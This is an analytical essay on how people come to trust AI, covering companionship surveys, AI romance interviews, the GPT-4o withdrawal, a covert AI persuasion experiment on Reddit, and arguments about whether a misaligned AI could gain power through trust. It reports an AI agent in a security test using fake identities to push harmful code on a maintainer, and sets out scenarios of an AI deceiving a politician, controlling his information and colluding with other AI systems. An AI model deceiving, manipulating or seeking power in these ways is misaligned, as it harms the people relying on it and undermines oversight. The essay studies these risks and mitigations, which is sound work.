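Before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked their 2,028 British participants about their earlier use of AI. In the past year, 33 per cent had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8 per cent doing so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Of those who had used it in this way, 68 per cent had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship, so a survey that counted only users of companion apps would miss most of them.

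However, everyone in the sample had volunteered to talk to an AI for a month, and people who dislike the idea were unlikely to sign up. The true figure for British adults may therefore be below a third. "Social interaction" is also a broad category, and some people may count joking with ChatGPT.

Younger people were more likely to have sought company or support from AI. The odds fell by 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 55-year-old's odds were a little over half those of a 25-year-old. How much people used AI in general mattered far more, with heavy users 11 times as likely as light users to have sought company or support from it. If that figure is a ratio of odds, like the one for age, it would correspond to, for example, 10 per cent of light users and 55 per cent of heavy users.

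Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely than ordinary voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group did so. This similarity is surprising because the two groups' conversations differed so much. One reason may be that the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people who used it most never saw the survey. Answering was also optional for those who did see it.

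For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend expressed more affection and sought more support than those who disagreed, so the answers reflected something about how people used it. ChatGPT also used pet names more often with people who described it in such intimate terms. It may have encouraged them to see it this way, or they may have asked it to use the names.

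### "AI" and the chatbot on one's phone

Many surveys ask about AI in general, such as the Chinese survey that included a statement about letting AI make all decisions. Someone can reject that statement and still ask ChatGPT about a rash. The word "AI" makes people think of job losses and machines beyond anyone's control, but they know their own chatbot from using it for tasks like writing a difficult letter.

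Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most were very sceptical about what AI would do to society, and some feared mass unemployment, loneliness or even human extinction. The participants still used it every day because they felt it made them more capable, and they didn't plan to stop.

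Their use didn't seem to depend on trusting the chatbot's answers either. A medical student who asked for investment advice found out late in the conversation that the chatbot had made up an important figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." If trust means willingness to be vulnerable, he may be wrong about himself, since he had been relying on that figure until he caught the mistake. A survey would have recorded him as distrustful, even though a log would have shown him taking financial advice from a chatbot.

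Beacock and colleagues conclude that models based on trust can't fully explain why people keep using chatbots. This is plausible, but they recruited people who already used chatbots daily. That excluded anyone who had quit after a chatbot made a bad mistake, so the study can't show how often lost trust leads people to stop using them.

Some people also rely on a chatbot because they have no alternative, so their use reflects that lack at least as much as it reflects trust. In a 2026 Anthropic study, some people told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Only 22 per cent of those who wanted guidance mentioned any other source of support, although people don't always mention the support they have when they ask a question.

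### Do trusting people use AI more, or does use build trust?

Heavy users differ from light users in many of these studies, and at least some of the difference must have been there from the start. In the month-long trial that Phang and colleagues also analysed, people who were lonelier when it began tended to have conversations with more emotional cues. Because the loneliness came first, this suggests that lonely people express more of their feelings to a chatbot.

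Selection also occurs when people leave. Suppose half of a chatbot's users trust it and half are wary. Every month, 5 per cent of the trusting users and 20 per cent of the wary ones stop using it. After six months, 74 per cent of the remaining users trust it, even though no one has changed their mind.

Trends in usage logs are hard to interpret. In Claude conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Personal topics also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable showing vulnerability or asking for advice as they got used to Claude, which would mean that trust grew through use. They also suggest that the mix of people leaving ratings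 may have changed. For example, when a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. New Claude models released around the time of the sharp rise may also have contributed.

Records that follow the same people over time avoid some of these problems. Phang and colleagues tracked power users for up to three months and calculated, for each person and each cue, whether the share of conversations containing the cue was rising or falling. The share was flat or falling for most people and rose for a small group. This seems to count against the idea that heavy use steadily draws people into a closer relationship with the AI.

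But a person joined this group on a day when she used voice mode unusually heavily. If she joined during a break-up, her conversations would have become less emotional afterwards even if her attachment to ChatGPT was slowly growing. Many of these people had also used ChatGPT before the tracking began, so any early growth in trust would already have happened. The researchers asked for people's opinions of ChatGPT only once, in November 2024, so the tracking shows changes in how people talked but not in how much they trusted ChatGPT.

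To tell whether use builds trust or trust leads to use, researchers would need to ask the same people about their trust several times, starting before they use a chatbot much and continuing even if they stop. They could then compare people who began with equal trust and see whether those who used the chatbot more came to trust it more. But an illness or a divorce might increase both use and trust, so random assignment would give a clearer answer. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides part of that answer. A month with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to seek company from AI later, so use can create some of the demand for more use. But the trial can't show how much of the difference between heavy and light users arose this way.

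## Interviews and individual cases

Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot can explain how it happened, which is hard to see in a usage log. One such account shows that this can happen, and may show the steps that led to it, as the interviews with scam insiders did. It can't show how common the outcome is, because most people who just get help from a chatbot and leave have no story that a researcher or reporter would look for. People also tell their stories knowing how they ended, and may give early events a meaning those events didn't have at the time.

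### From practical help to romance

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. They recruited participants mainly through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote. The interviews averaged about 48 minutes. Some participants used companion or role-play apps, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

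Only one of the 17 participants had set out to date an AI. The other 16 were curious about the technology or had seen other people's AI partners on social media. For six participants, playful or practical conversations gradually became personal. One woman asked for workout advice, went on to talk about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding ceremony with the AI. She bought rings but is afraid to wear them around her husband. Another woman consulted ChatGPT about a legal case and noticed it had begun "sharing more emotional things".

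Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a similar case. Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude declared their love for each other. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid romantic role-play, but this evidently doesn't always prevent such relationships.

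Earlier research put more weight on loneliness. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) summarises studies in which isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships were among the main reasons people turned to AI companions. Both explanations may be right, since people can first open an app out of curiosity and keep coming back out of loneliness. Nine of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed felt lonely or lacked emotional support.

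Starting with practical tasks could make trust easier to form. Someone who gets good workout advice from a chatbot has some reason to respect its ability, and may then assume that it also understands marriages. She also has less reason to be wary than someone who downloads a companion app knowing what it is for. But the interviews can't test this, because Ma and colleagues recruited only people who had had a romance with an AI, which left out anyone who began with practical questions and never had one.

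The participants' stories fit social penetration theory. One man said he and his AI partner first talked mostly about "herself and her mind", and he then told her his first name, age and roughly where he lived. Small signs of care mattered too. One woman was touched when, after she had a nightmare, her AI partner suggested that she buy a night light and message the AI before going to sleep.

### Why some people trusted the AI more than other people

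Many of participants' reasons for trusting an AI concerned things it wouldn't do. One woman said that people shared screenshots of her messages to gossip about her, and that she felt safe with an AI. Others described their AI partners as patient, reliable or non-judgemental. The woman with the rings said she trusted hers more than her best friend. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes the strength of these bonds largely to the AI always being available and seeming not to judge.

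Trusting something because it has no motive to hurt you, as people trust a locked diary, is close to what some philosophers call mere reliance. But participants also thought their AI partners cared about them, which is a reason to trust a friend but not a diary. In effect, they assumed that the AI could love them while having too little of a mind to betray them.

One woman said that AI "hasn't proved yet that they can be bad", while humans had proved it over and over. She was judging AI by its track record but, as in the repeated trust game, a good record is weak evidence of trustworthiness if behaving badly would never have benefited the AI.

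It also leaves out the company that runs the AI partner. The AI won't gossip with its user's friends, but the company stores many of these conversations, and they could leak. Eleven participants feared that other people might see their conversations, and seven worried about how the platforms monitored or used their data. Many trusted the character but distrusted the company, although both were part of the same service. The woman who had asked about a legal case said she would choose her AI partner over privacy "every single day".

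One participant wanted to send her AI partner a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. The AI told her that it wouldn't store the photo, and she sent one. A chatbot generally has no control over what its company keeps, so the promise was no evidence that the photo wouldn't be stored, but it seems to have reassured her. She might have sent the photo anyway, since she had already said how much she wanted to. Another participant stopped sending pictures of his face after his AI objected.

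AI partners influenced whether people took part in the study. Two participants said they had joined because their partner encouraged them, and several other people consulted theirs and then declined. The decision was real but had little at stake, and these people knew they were talking to an AI.

All 17 said that they had shared more as they became closer to the AI. But the interviewers had partly prompted this answer. To help people recognise when exploration had turned into intimacy, they suggested looking for signs such as trust and the sensitivity of what was shared. Someone who judges intimacy by how much she discloses will report that the two grew together.

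### Meaningful bonds, but not proven attachment

Participants spoke of love, and journalists often describe such people as attached or addicted, words that psychologists use more narrowly. Someone is attached to another person if she wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort when distressed, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, neglecting other parts of life for it, or continuing despite serious harm. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening because it calms him may be neither attached nor addicted.

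Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a critical review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots that applied these definitions. The review, by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, found that people form personally meaningful bonds with AI, but that the studies didn't demonstrate attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one study, 90 per cent of surveyed students who used the companion app Replika said they felt at least moderate social support from it. Feeling supported is a real benefit, but it is only one part of attachment.

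The review doesn't show that attachment to an AI is impossible or even rare. The records of its original search were lost, and it may not include every relevant study. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and studies that didn't measure all the signs of attachment could hardly have shown that it existed.

Julian De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, reads the evidence differently and argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, according to Harvard D3's summary. His evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users, who stayed close to the AI by making it part of their routines. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports another study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality, which looks like distress at separation.

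It is easier to find all four signs across a group of users than in any one user. If 40 per cent of users showed each sign, and the signs were unrelated, fewer than 3 per cent would show all four (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). The signs are probably correlated, so the true share would be higher, but measuring how much higher would require a study of all four in the same people. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026) reviewed research on problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found the field fragmented, and called for clearer definitions and more studies that follow people over time.

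Whether someone's bond with a chatbot counts as attachment matters less for understanding trust than it does for a clinician. Someone can give a chatbot her bank details without being attached to it, or miss it badly while doubting every fact it gives her. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people and chatbots can have frequent, varied conversations and influence each other, which are features of close relationships. This influence can occur without a bond that meets the textbook definition of attachment.

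### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users objected strongly. According to VentureBeat, they organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and argued that the old model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable for everyday tasks and personal support. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

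On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning street protests, including at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal, but kept the model available to software developers.

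OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people still used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying subscribers.

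The reversal in 2025 counts as influence, since OpenAI presumably wouldn't have brought GPT-4o back if people hadn't liked it so much. But there is no evidence that the model tried to bring this about. OpenAI had built a model so agreeable that critics called one version sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users grew fond of the model, and some were customers the company didn't want to lose. Users' affection can therefore protect a model that has no plan to survive.

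It is hard to say how much of the protest came from affection for GPT-4o. Some users had built their working routines around the model, and people also complain when a company discontinues a word processor they know well. The protest protected the model only briefly, as OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT six months after bringing it back.

The protests also show that users don't always transfer their trust in a model to its replacement, even when the replacement shares its name and history. The new model was still ChatGPT, but these users noticed that its manner had changed and rejected it. Users who noticed nothing, or preferred the new model, had no reason to protest, so the protests can't show how many people would accept an unfamiliar model in place of one they trusted.

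### A covert experiment on Reddit

Unlike GPT-4o's users, the members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview did not know that they were talking to an AI. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, even slightly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the forum. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

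The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported how often each kind of comment earned a delta:

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that received guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% |
| Human members of the forum | 3% |

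The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the accounts had used false stories of trauma to manipulate people who came for an honest argument. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

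The Reddit results never went through peer review, and the comparison with humans is weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. Human members reply to whatever they like, sometimes in a hurry, so their average includes many comments that nobody expected to change a mind. Posters also award deltas publicly, and some may do so out of politeness. The randomised experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are a better guide. In those, the AI moved people's opinions nearly three times as far as ordinary members of the public did, whereas the ratio on Reddit was almost six to one for the most successful AI comments.

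The draft is even less informative about social means. The researchers varied what the AI knew about the poster, but not whether the account claimed a personal history, so the invented survivors and counsellors may have added a great deal to the AI's success or nothing. Knowing about the poster seems to have added very little (18 per cent with that knowledge, 17 without). Because no account was labelled as an AI, the experiment can't show whether any of this would have worked with a label.

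### A maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI agent in one of its security tests had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Open-source projects accept contributions from strangers, so their maintainers have to decide whom to trust. Many give newcomers little authority until they have done useful work for some time. AISI attributes the refusal to good security practice, human judgement and caution about AI-generated code. A maintainer who sees that code is harmful can reject it whoever sent it, so the refusal is better evidence for checking the work than for relying on a contributor's past.

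This case is also only one refusal. If each of 50 maintainers had a 2 per cent chance of giving in to such pressure, an agent that approached them all would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), unless someone raised the alarm first. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests, which gave the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards. It adds that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists warned against letting one person's judgement decide such approvals. Two reviewers who each miss one harmful change in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated.

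Demanding a track record stops an attacker who is in a hurry, but a patient attacker can earn one. A contributor called Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used open-source program, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024 an engineer discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a back door in the program. Other accounts, probably also false, had urged the original maintainer to share control. Nobody has shown that AI was involved.

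Two years of work is a lot for a human attacker, and much of the value of a long record comes from the effort it takes to build. If AI agents can do the same work with little effort under many names, a record of small, useful contributions will become weaker evidence of good intentions, and projects will have to rely more on examining the code.

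## Arguments about a far more capable AI

Experiments and interviews can only show how people respond to existing AI systems. Whether a much more capable one could gain influence through trust is a matter for argument, and most of the arguments come from people who study AI risk. They usually imagine a *misaligned* system, one with goals its makers didn't intend, because it would have its own reasons to seek influence.

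### Why it might succeed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation in a short list of "superpowers". These are skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He also suggested that an AI could use one skill to acquire another, so a system that was very good at AI research but bad with people might build itself social skills. If so, later systems could be socially skilled even if early ones were clumsy. But the argument is about which skills such an AI would want, and it leaves open how far anyone could manipulate people.

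Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, tried to be more exact about how persuasive an AI could be. She thought existing methods of mass persuasion were weak. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, for example, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But a campaign can spend only a few minutes with each voter. An AI that talked to someone every day might, like a spouse, have years to influence them, and might influence them about as much as an opinionated and charismatic spouse would.

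Barnes described two ways this could happen. A companion bot would form an emotional bond with its user over months and pass on whatever opinions its operator chose. An assistant bot would give good answers to questions its user could check, so they would come to trust it on questions they couldn't check and let it choose which news they saw. Barnes gave each a 30 per cent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15 per cent chance to a stronger kind of persuasion, in which people often come to trust an AI above other sources even after a warning that it may be lying. She called the numbers "very made-up".

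Barnes also pointed out that the AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone permanently. It would only need people to come back before the effect wore off. Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by m points, and a fraction r of any shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

m + mr + mr² + … = m/(1 − r).

If m is 10 points and r is three-quarters, the total approaches 40 points. That value of r is plausible for monthly conversations. If the AI's effect in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues faded steadily over the roughly seven months before the follow-up, about three-quarters of it survived each month. But 40 points is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since people are probably less moved by hearing the same case for the tenth time, and the effect may have faded fastest in the first few weeks.

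A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), imagines a politician advised by an AI that is better than people at every job they can do remotely. He ignores its warning about an infrastructure bill, and after his state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, he learns to listen to it. Later the AI tells him, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. A think tank's report, emails from constituents and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm this, but the AI has influenced all of them. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest arguments.

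The politician could reason well and still be wrong, because an AI that controls his information can make one lie look like six separate confirmations. Suppose he starts out 5 per cent sure that the adviser is disloyal, and each source is three times as likely to suggest disloyalty if the adviser is disloyal as it is if the adviser is loyal. If six independent sources suggest disloyalty, he should be 97 per cent sure (odds of 1 to 19, multiplied by 3⁶). If all six are repeating one source, they should count only once, and he should be 14 per cent sure.

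The post makes only a moderate claim about what people would believe. According to the post, even this AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and it wouldn't need to. But the post's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the AI tries hard to deceive people, different AI systems help one another deceive them, and nobody has taken precautions.

Another LessWrong post, *slightly super persuasion will do*, argues that an AI could work through a few ambitious people. It could support several of them, as an investor backs several companies, and give more help to those who make progress. A commenter imagines a likeable AI bringing together talented people who would never cooperate otherwise, because they all trust it. The commenter doubts this will happen soon, because they have noticed that the people who fall in love with current chatbots are rarely the engineers and security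 experts such a plan would need.

An AI would also have more time than any human persuader. A canvasser who has 14-minute conversations can talk to about 34 people in eight hours, whereas an AI service can hold millions of conversations at once. An AI can also wait, like the selfish trustee in the repeated trust game who behaves honestly until the stake is high enough.

### Why it might struggle

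According to the opposing argument, people usually prefer to give power to someone who is like them, whom they or their friends know, and who will answer for what she does. A club treasurer who steals the funds can lose her job, her friends and her freedom. An AI didn't grow up with anyone and cannot be sent to prison. Institutions also have rules that make rapport less useful, such as requiring two signatures on every payment, even when the person asking for the money is well liked.

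Katja Grace made a large part of this argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), although she said little about likeness. She argued that intelligence is only one source of power, alongside money, social standing, allies and "evident trustworthiness". A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, mostly because of the society around them. An AI's power would likewise depend on what people let it do, which might not be much.

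Grace also thought that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value. Using a system whose aims are unknown is a risk, even if those aims are harmless. An employer who cares about trustworthiness should therefore choose a person with good software over an AI that is only slightly better. She also raised the possibility that people can't be manipulated much more than they already are, in which case they would soon learn to resist better advertisements.

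This argument is strongest against an AI that people already distrust. Grace describes a world in which everyone knows that AI systems are power-seeking psychopaths, and this knowledge is mainly what holds them back. Even in that world, she sees a constant risk that the systems' claims to be an oppressed minority will move people to willingly give them power. An AI that had served people well for five years would have a much better reputation than those systems, whatever its real aims.

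People may not think of an AI as a stranger. Project Liberty's *5 ai paradoxes* cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey in which people trusted AI chatbots slightly less than family doctors and research institutions but more than elected officials, civil servants and faith leaders. Participants often said this was because a chatbot has no agenda or ambition. But people can trust a chatbot more than an elected official without wanting it to govern.

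The ranking also shows that accountability doesn't guarantee trust, since voters can remove elected officials but can't remove a chatbot. Accountability is useful because it lets people give power to someone they don't fully trust, since they can watch that person and take the power back. A sceptic can therefore accept that people trust AI and still expect them to keep control of it.

Evolution provides another reason for doubt, which Barnes raised against her own case. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the past, so simple tricks shouldn't let an untrusted party control someone after a short conversation. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* adds that human minds evolved to persuade but not to do mathematics, and therefore expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion. This is a good argument against a chatbot being able to control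 strangers. It is a weaker argument against a trusted adviser being able to influence people, because those who refused to learn from anyone would have done badly too.

That post also reports a friend's view that power works something like an efficient market. If someone finds a new way to gain power, others notice and copy it or fight back. Unlike a computer program, which keeps a weakness until someone fixes it, people adapt during the attack. The post's reply is that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could fail for years while it waited for a crisis. But Lenin and Napoleon succeeded where many more tried and failed. An AI caught plotting might also do worse than a failed revolutionary, because its makers could retrain or shut down every copy.

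A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs* compares AI systems to human technical advisers, who often have aims of their own, such as making the threats in their field seem larger than they are. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, but democracies have survived this. The author replies that an AI would also act as the politician's assistant, summarising documents and conversations for him and for his colleagues. Human advisers rarely control what everyone around a decision-maker reads. They also usually leave the decision-maker to work out whether they are right, but he may hand that work over to an AI.

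A rival AI system might also expose a lie, but according to the post, it would have to be able to notice the lie and want to expose it. Even then, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AI systems make, or trust one of them for no good reason. These doubts are fair, but collusion isn't easy either, because two systems with different goals would have to agree on a lie without anyone noticing, and each would have to rely on the other not to betray it.

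### Four steps to serious influence

The two sides are often arguing about different stages of one process. To gain serious power through trust, an AI would have to complete four steps:

1. It gets access to people whose decisions matter.
2. They come to trust it in one domain.
3. Their trust carries over to another domain.
4. They grant a high-stakes request although other people object.

**Access.** The first step is hardly in dispute. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and governments are adopting them too. *Powerful misaligned AIs* notes that in January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A commenter on the post mentions a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never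 happened. The AI presumably wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and nobody checked the evidence. An AI with access can therefore influence decisions before anyone has considered whether to trust it.

People can also withdraw access, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite the protests. But this becomes harder as more work depends on a system, and a government that used one model for everything would have trouble switching it off.

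A commenter on Barnes's essay thought that persuasion could become dangerous even without charming chatbots. In their scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, and human propagandists use it on everyone else. This doesn't require the public to trust an AI. But the influence goes to whoever controls the tools, so this isn't a way for an AI to gain power for itself.

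**Trust in one domain.** The evidence for the second step is good, at least over short periods. Jones and colleagues found that a few right answers could lead students to follow an AI adviser's wrong advice. The University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) describes six studies, with 2,744 participants, that suggest why trust forms so quickly. People expect an AI's performance to vary less than a person's, so they change their opinion of an AI more after seeing the same performance. When the researchers gave people equal information about how much each varied, this difference disappeared.

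This is what a simple statistical model predicts. Someone who expects a score of 50 and sees a score of 70 should move part of the way towards 70. The fraction is

V/(V + N),

where V measures how unsure she is about the performer's true ability, and N measures how much performance varies from one occasion to the next. If V is 100 and she thinks a person's N is also 100, she should move halfway, to 60. If she thinks the AI's N is only 25, she should move four-fifths of the way, to 66. After a score of 30, her estimate should fall to 40 for the person and 34 for the AI.

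An AI could therefore gain and lose trust equally quickly. This helps an AI that always performs well until it deceives someone. But exposing one lie could badly damage the AI's reputation, if people recognise it as a lie.

Warmth seems to add less at this stage, since people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues didn't find a warmer AI more helpful.

**From one domain to another.** Much depends on the third step, in which trust carries over from one domain to another, but there is little evidence about it. Barnes's assistant earns its user's trust on questions she can check, then relies on that trust for questions she can't. The politician trusts the AI about his adviser because it was right about a bill. Some carry-over would be reasonable, since a system that understands engineering and law may well understand office politics. But being right about a bill is evidence of ability,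 and almost no evidence of whether the AI would lie about a colleague.

Everett and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is specific to the agent and varies between contexts, which suggests it shouldn't spread automatically from one context to another. Some of the people who fell in love with a chatbot had first asked it practical questions, but interviews with them can't show how often this happens. A direct test of whether trust spreads would give people good advice they could check in one field, such as cooking, and then bad advice they couldn't check in another, such as insurance. A comparison group would get only the insurance advice.

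The evidence is weakest for the last step, the high-stakes request. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, the volunteers who installed the hidden AI's app thought they were doing a small favour for a person, and nobody argued against it. The open-source maintainer refused to accept harmful code despite pressure from an AI agent. People report following a chatbot's advice on serious personal matters, but most of that advice was probably sound. None of this evidence shows someone giving something very valuable to what she knows is an AI, over a colleague's objections.

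*Powerful misaligned AIs* would answer that the request may not look important. An AI could gain a great deal from many small decisions, such as whom to consult and which report to read first, without asking for anything that would make people stop and think. This is plausible, and it would make the influence hard to see. But the argument is then no longer about whether an AI can persuade people who object, because people wouldn't notice these decisions and so wouldn't object to them.

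Institutions can make this step harder if their members decide independently. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each member. If the members decide independently, the chance that it persuades at least three is about 0.9 per cent. If all five rely on the same AI's briefing and are persuaded together or not at all, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for one person. A committee also offers no protection if the AI is persuasive enough. With a 70 per cent chance of persuading each independent member, the AI would win a majority about 84 per cent of the time.

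The sceptics' point about institutions therefore holds when persuaders are weak and information comes from separate sources, but not in the situation that worries the other side, where one very persuasive system writes everybody's notes.

### Does persuasion grow with capability?

Many experiments on trust used models that companies have since improved on, such as PaLM 2, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. If models become more persuasive simply by becoming more capable, the older results underestimate how persuasive current models are.

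So far, training and instructions seem to have affected how persuasive AI models are more than model size has. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared 19 models, including some that the researchers had trained to persuade. This training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27 per cent. The researchers expected both to increase persuasiveness more in the near future than larger models or personalised arguments would. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

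A company could therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it much more intelligent. Barnes expected such training to be easy, because people can say whether a conversation changed their minds. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. One weakness she noted is that this method rewards the model for what people say right after the chat, which may differ from what they believe or do a month later.

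An AI could learn to persuade people without being deliberately trained to. Barnes warned that a company might train its assistant on customers' approval and end up with one that tells people what they want to hear. Later findings on sycophancy suggest she was right to worry.

The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested lost its lead in persuasion over coached debaters when its replies had to be as short and slow as theirs. This fits Grace's suggestion that AI may not have much room to improve, at least in a 14-minute exchange of short messages. But Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 462* that these constraints were artificial. Outside the laboratory, an AI can write as much as its reader will tolerate, so its advantage in speed and knowledge is real.

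A more capable AI might also do no better in a single conversation with a stranger but much better over a year, because it could plan further ahead, remember more and choose a better moment to ask for something. Nobody can tell from a 14-minute chat whether this is true.

### Influence through competence and through charm

The disagreement between *Powerful misaligned AIs* and its critic narrowed. The critic accepted that people would be tempted to let a very capable AI decide strategic questions for them, but thought it odd to call this persuasion. The author had already said that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion, because much of its influence would come from being useful and from controlling information.

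An AI can gain influence through competence, when people follow its advice because the advice is good, or through charm, when they follow it because they like the AI or feel close to it. The two can overlap, since people may think an adviser is more capable because they like her, but the evidence suggests that competence has more influence on most people. A good record greatly changed how often students followed an adviser, and information explained persuasion better than rapport did. A month of warmth had much smaller effects on confiding and reliance. Charm may matter more for the minority who become strongly attached, and for bringing people back.

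An AI adviser can be useful enough to be worth following even though it isn't trustworthy, so real competence is not by itself a safe ground for trust. Suppose an AI's advice gains a politician $1,000 on each of 1,000 decisions, and on one further decision it betrays him at a cost of $500,000. He still comes out $500,000 ahead by following it every time. He might therefore follow the advice even if he knew that the betrayal was coming, especially if the loss fell on someone else.

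He would do better still by checking the decisions where he has most to lose. If each check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 decisions takes 167 hours, but checking the 20 most important takes less than three and a half. This works only if he can tell which decisions are important, and an AI trying to deceive him would have a reason to do it in one that looked minor.

*Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that competition will discourage checking, because people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose to people who don't. That can happen, but it isn't inevitable. Airlines compete fiercely and still inspect their planes, partly because regulators make all of them do it. A rule requiring every government department or every company to check its AI would remove much of the advantage of skipping the checks.

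The post also suggests placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and not giving a large shared memory to all the copies used across a government. Barnes proposed independent standards for truthfulness and advised companies not to train models on naive customer feedback. Most of these measures would work against an AI that wins trust through competence as well as one that wins it through charm. A label saying "this is an AI" would do little to protect the politician, who already knows that it is an AI and trusts it because it was right about the bill.
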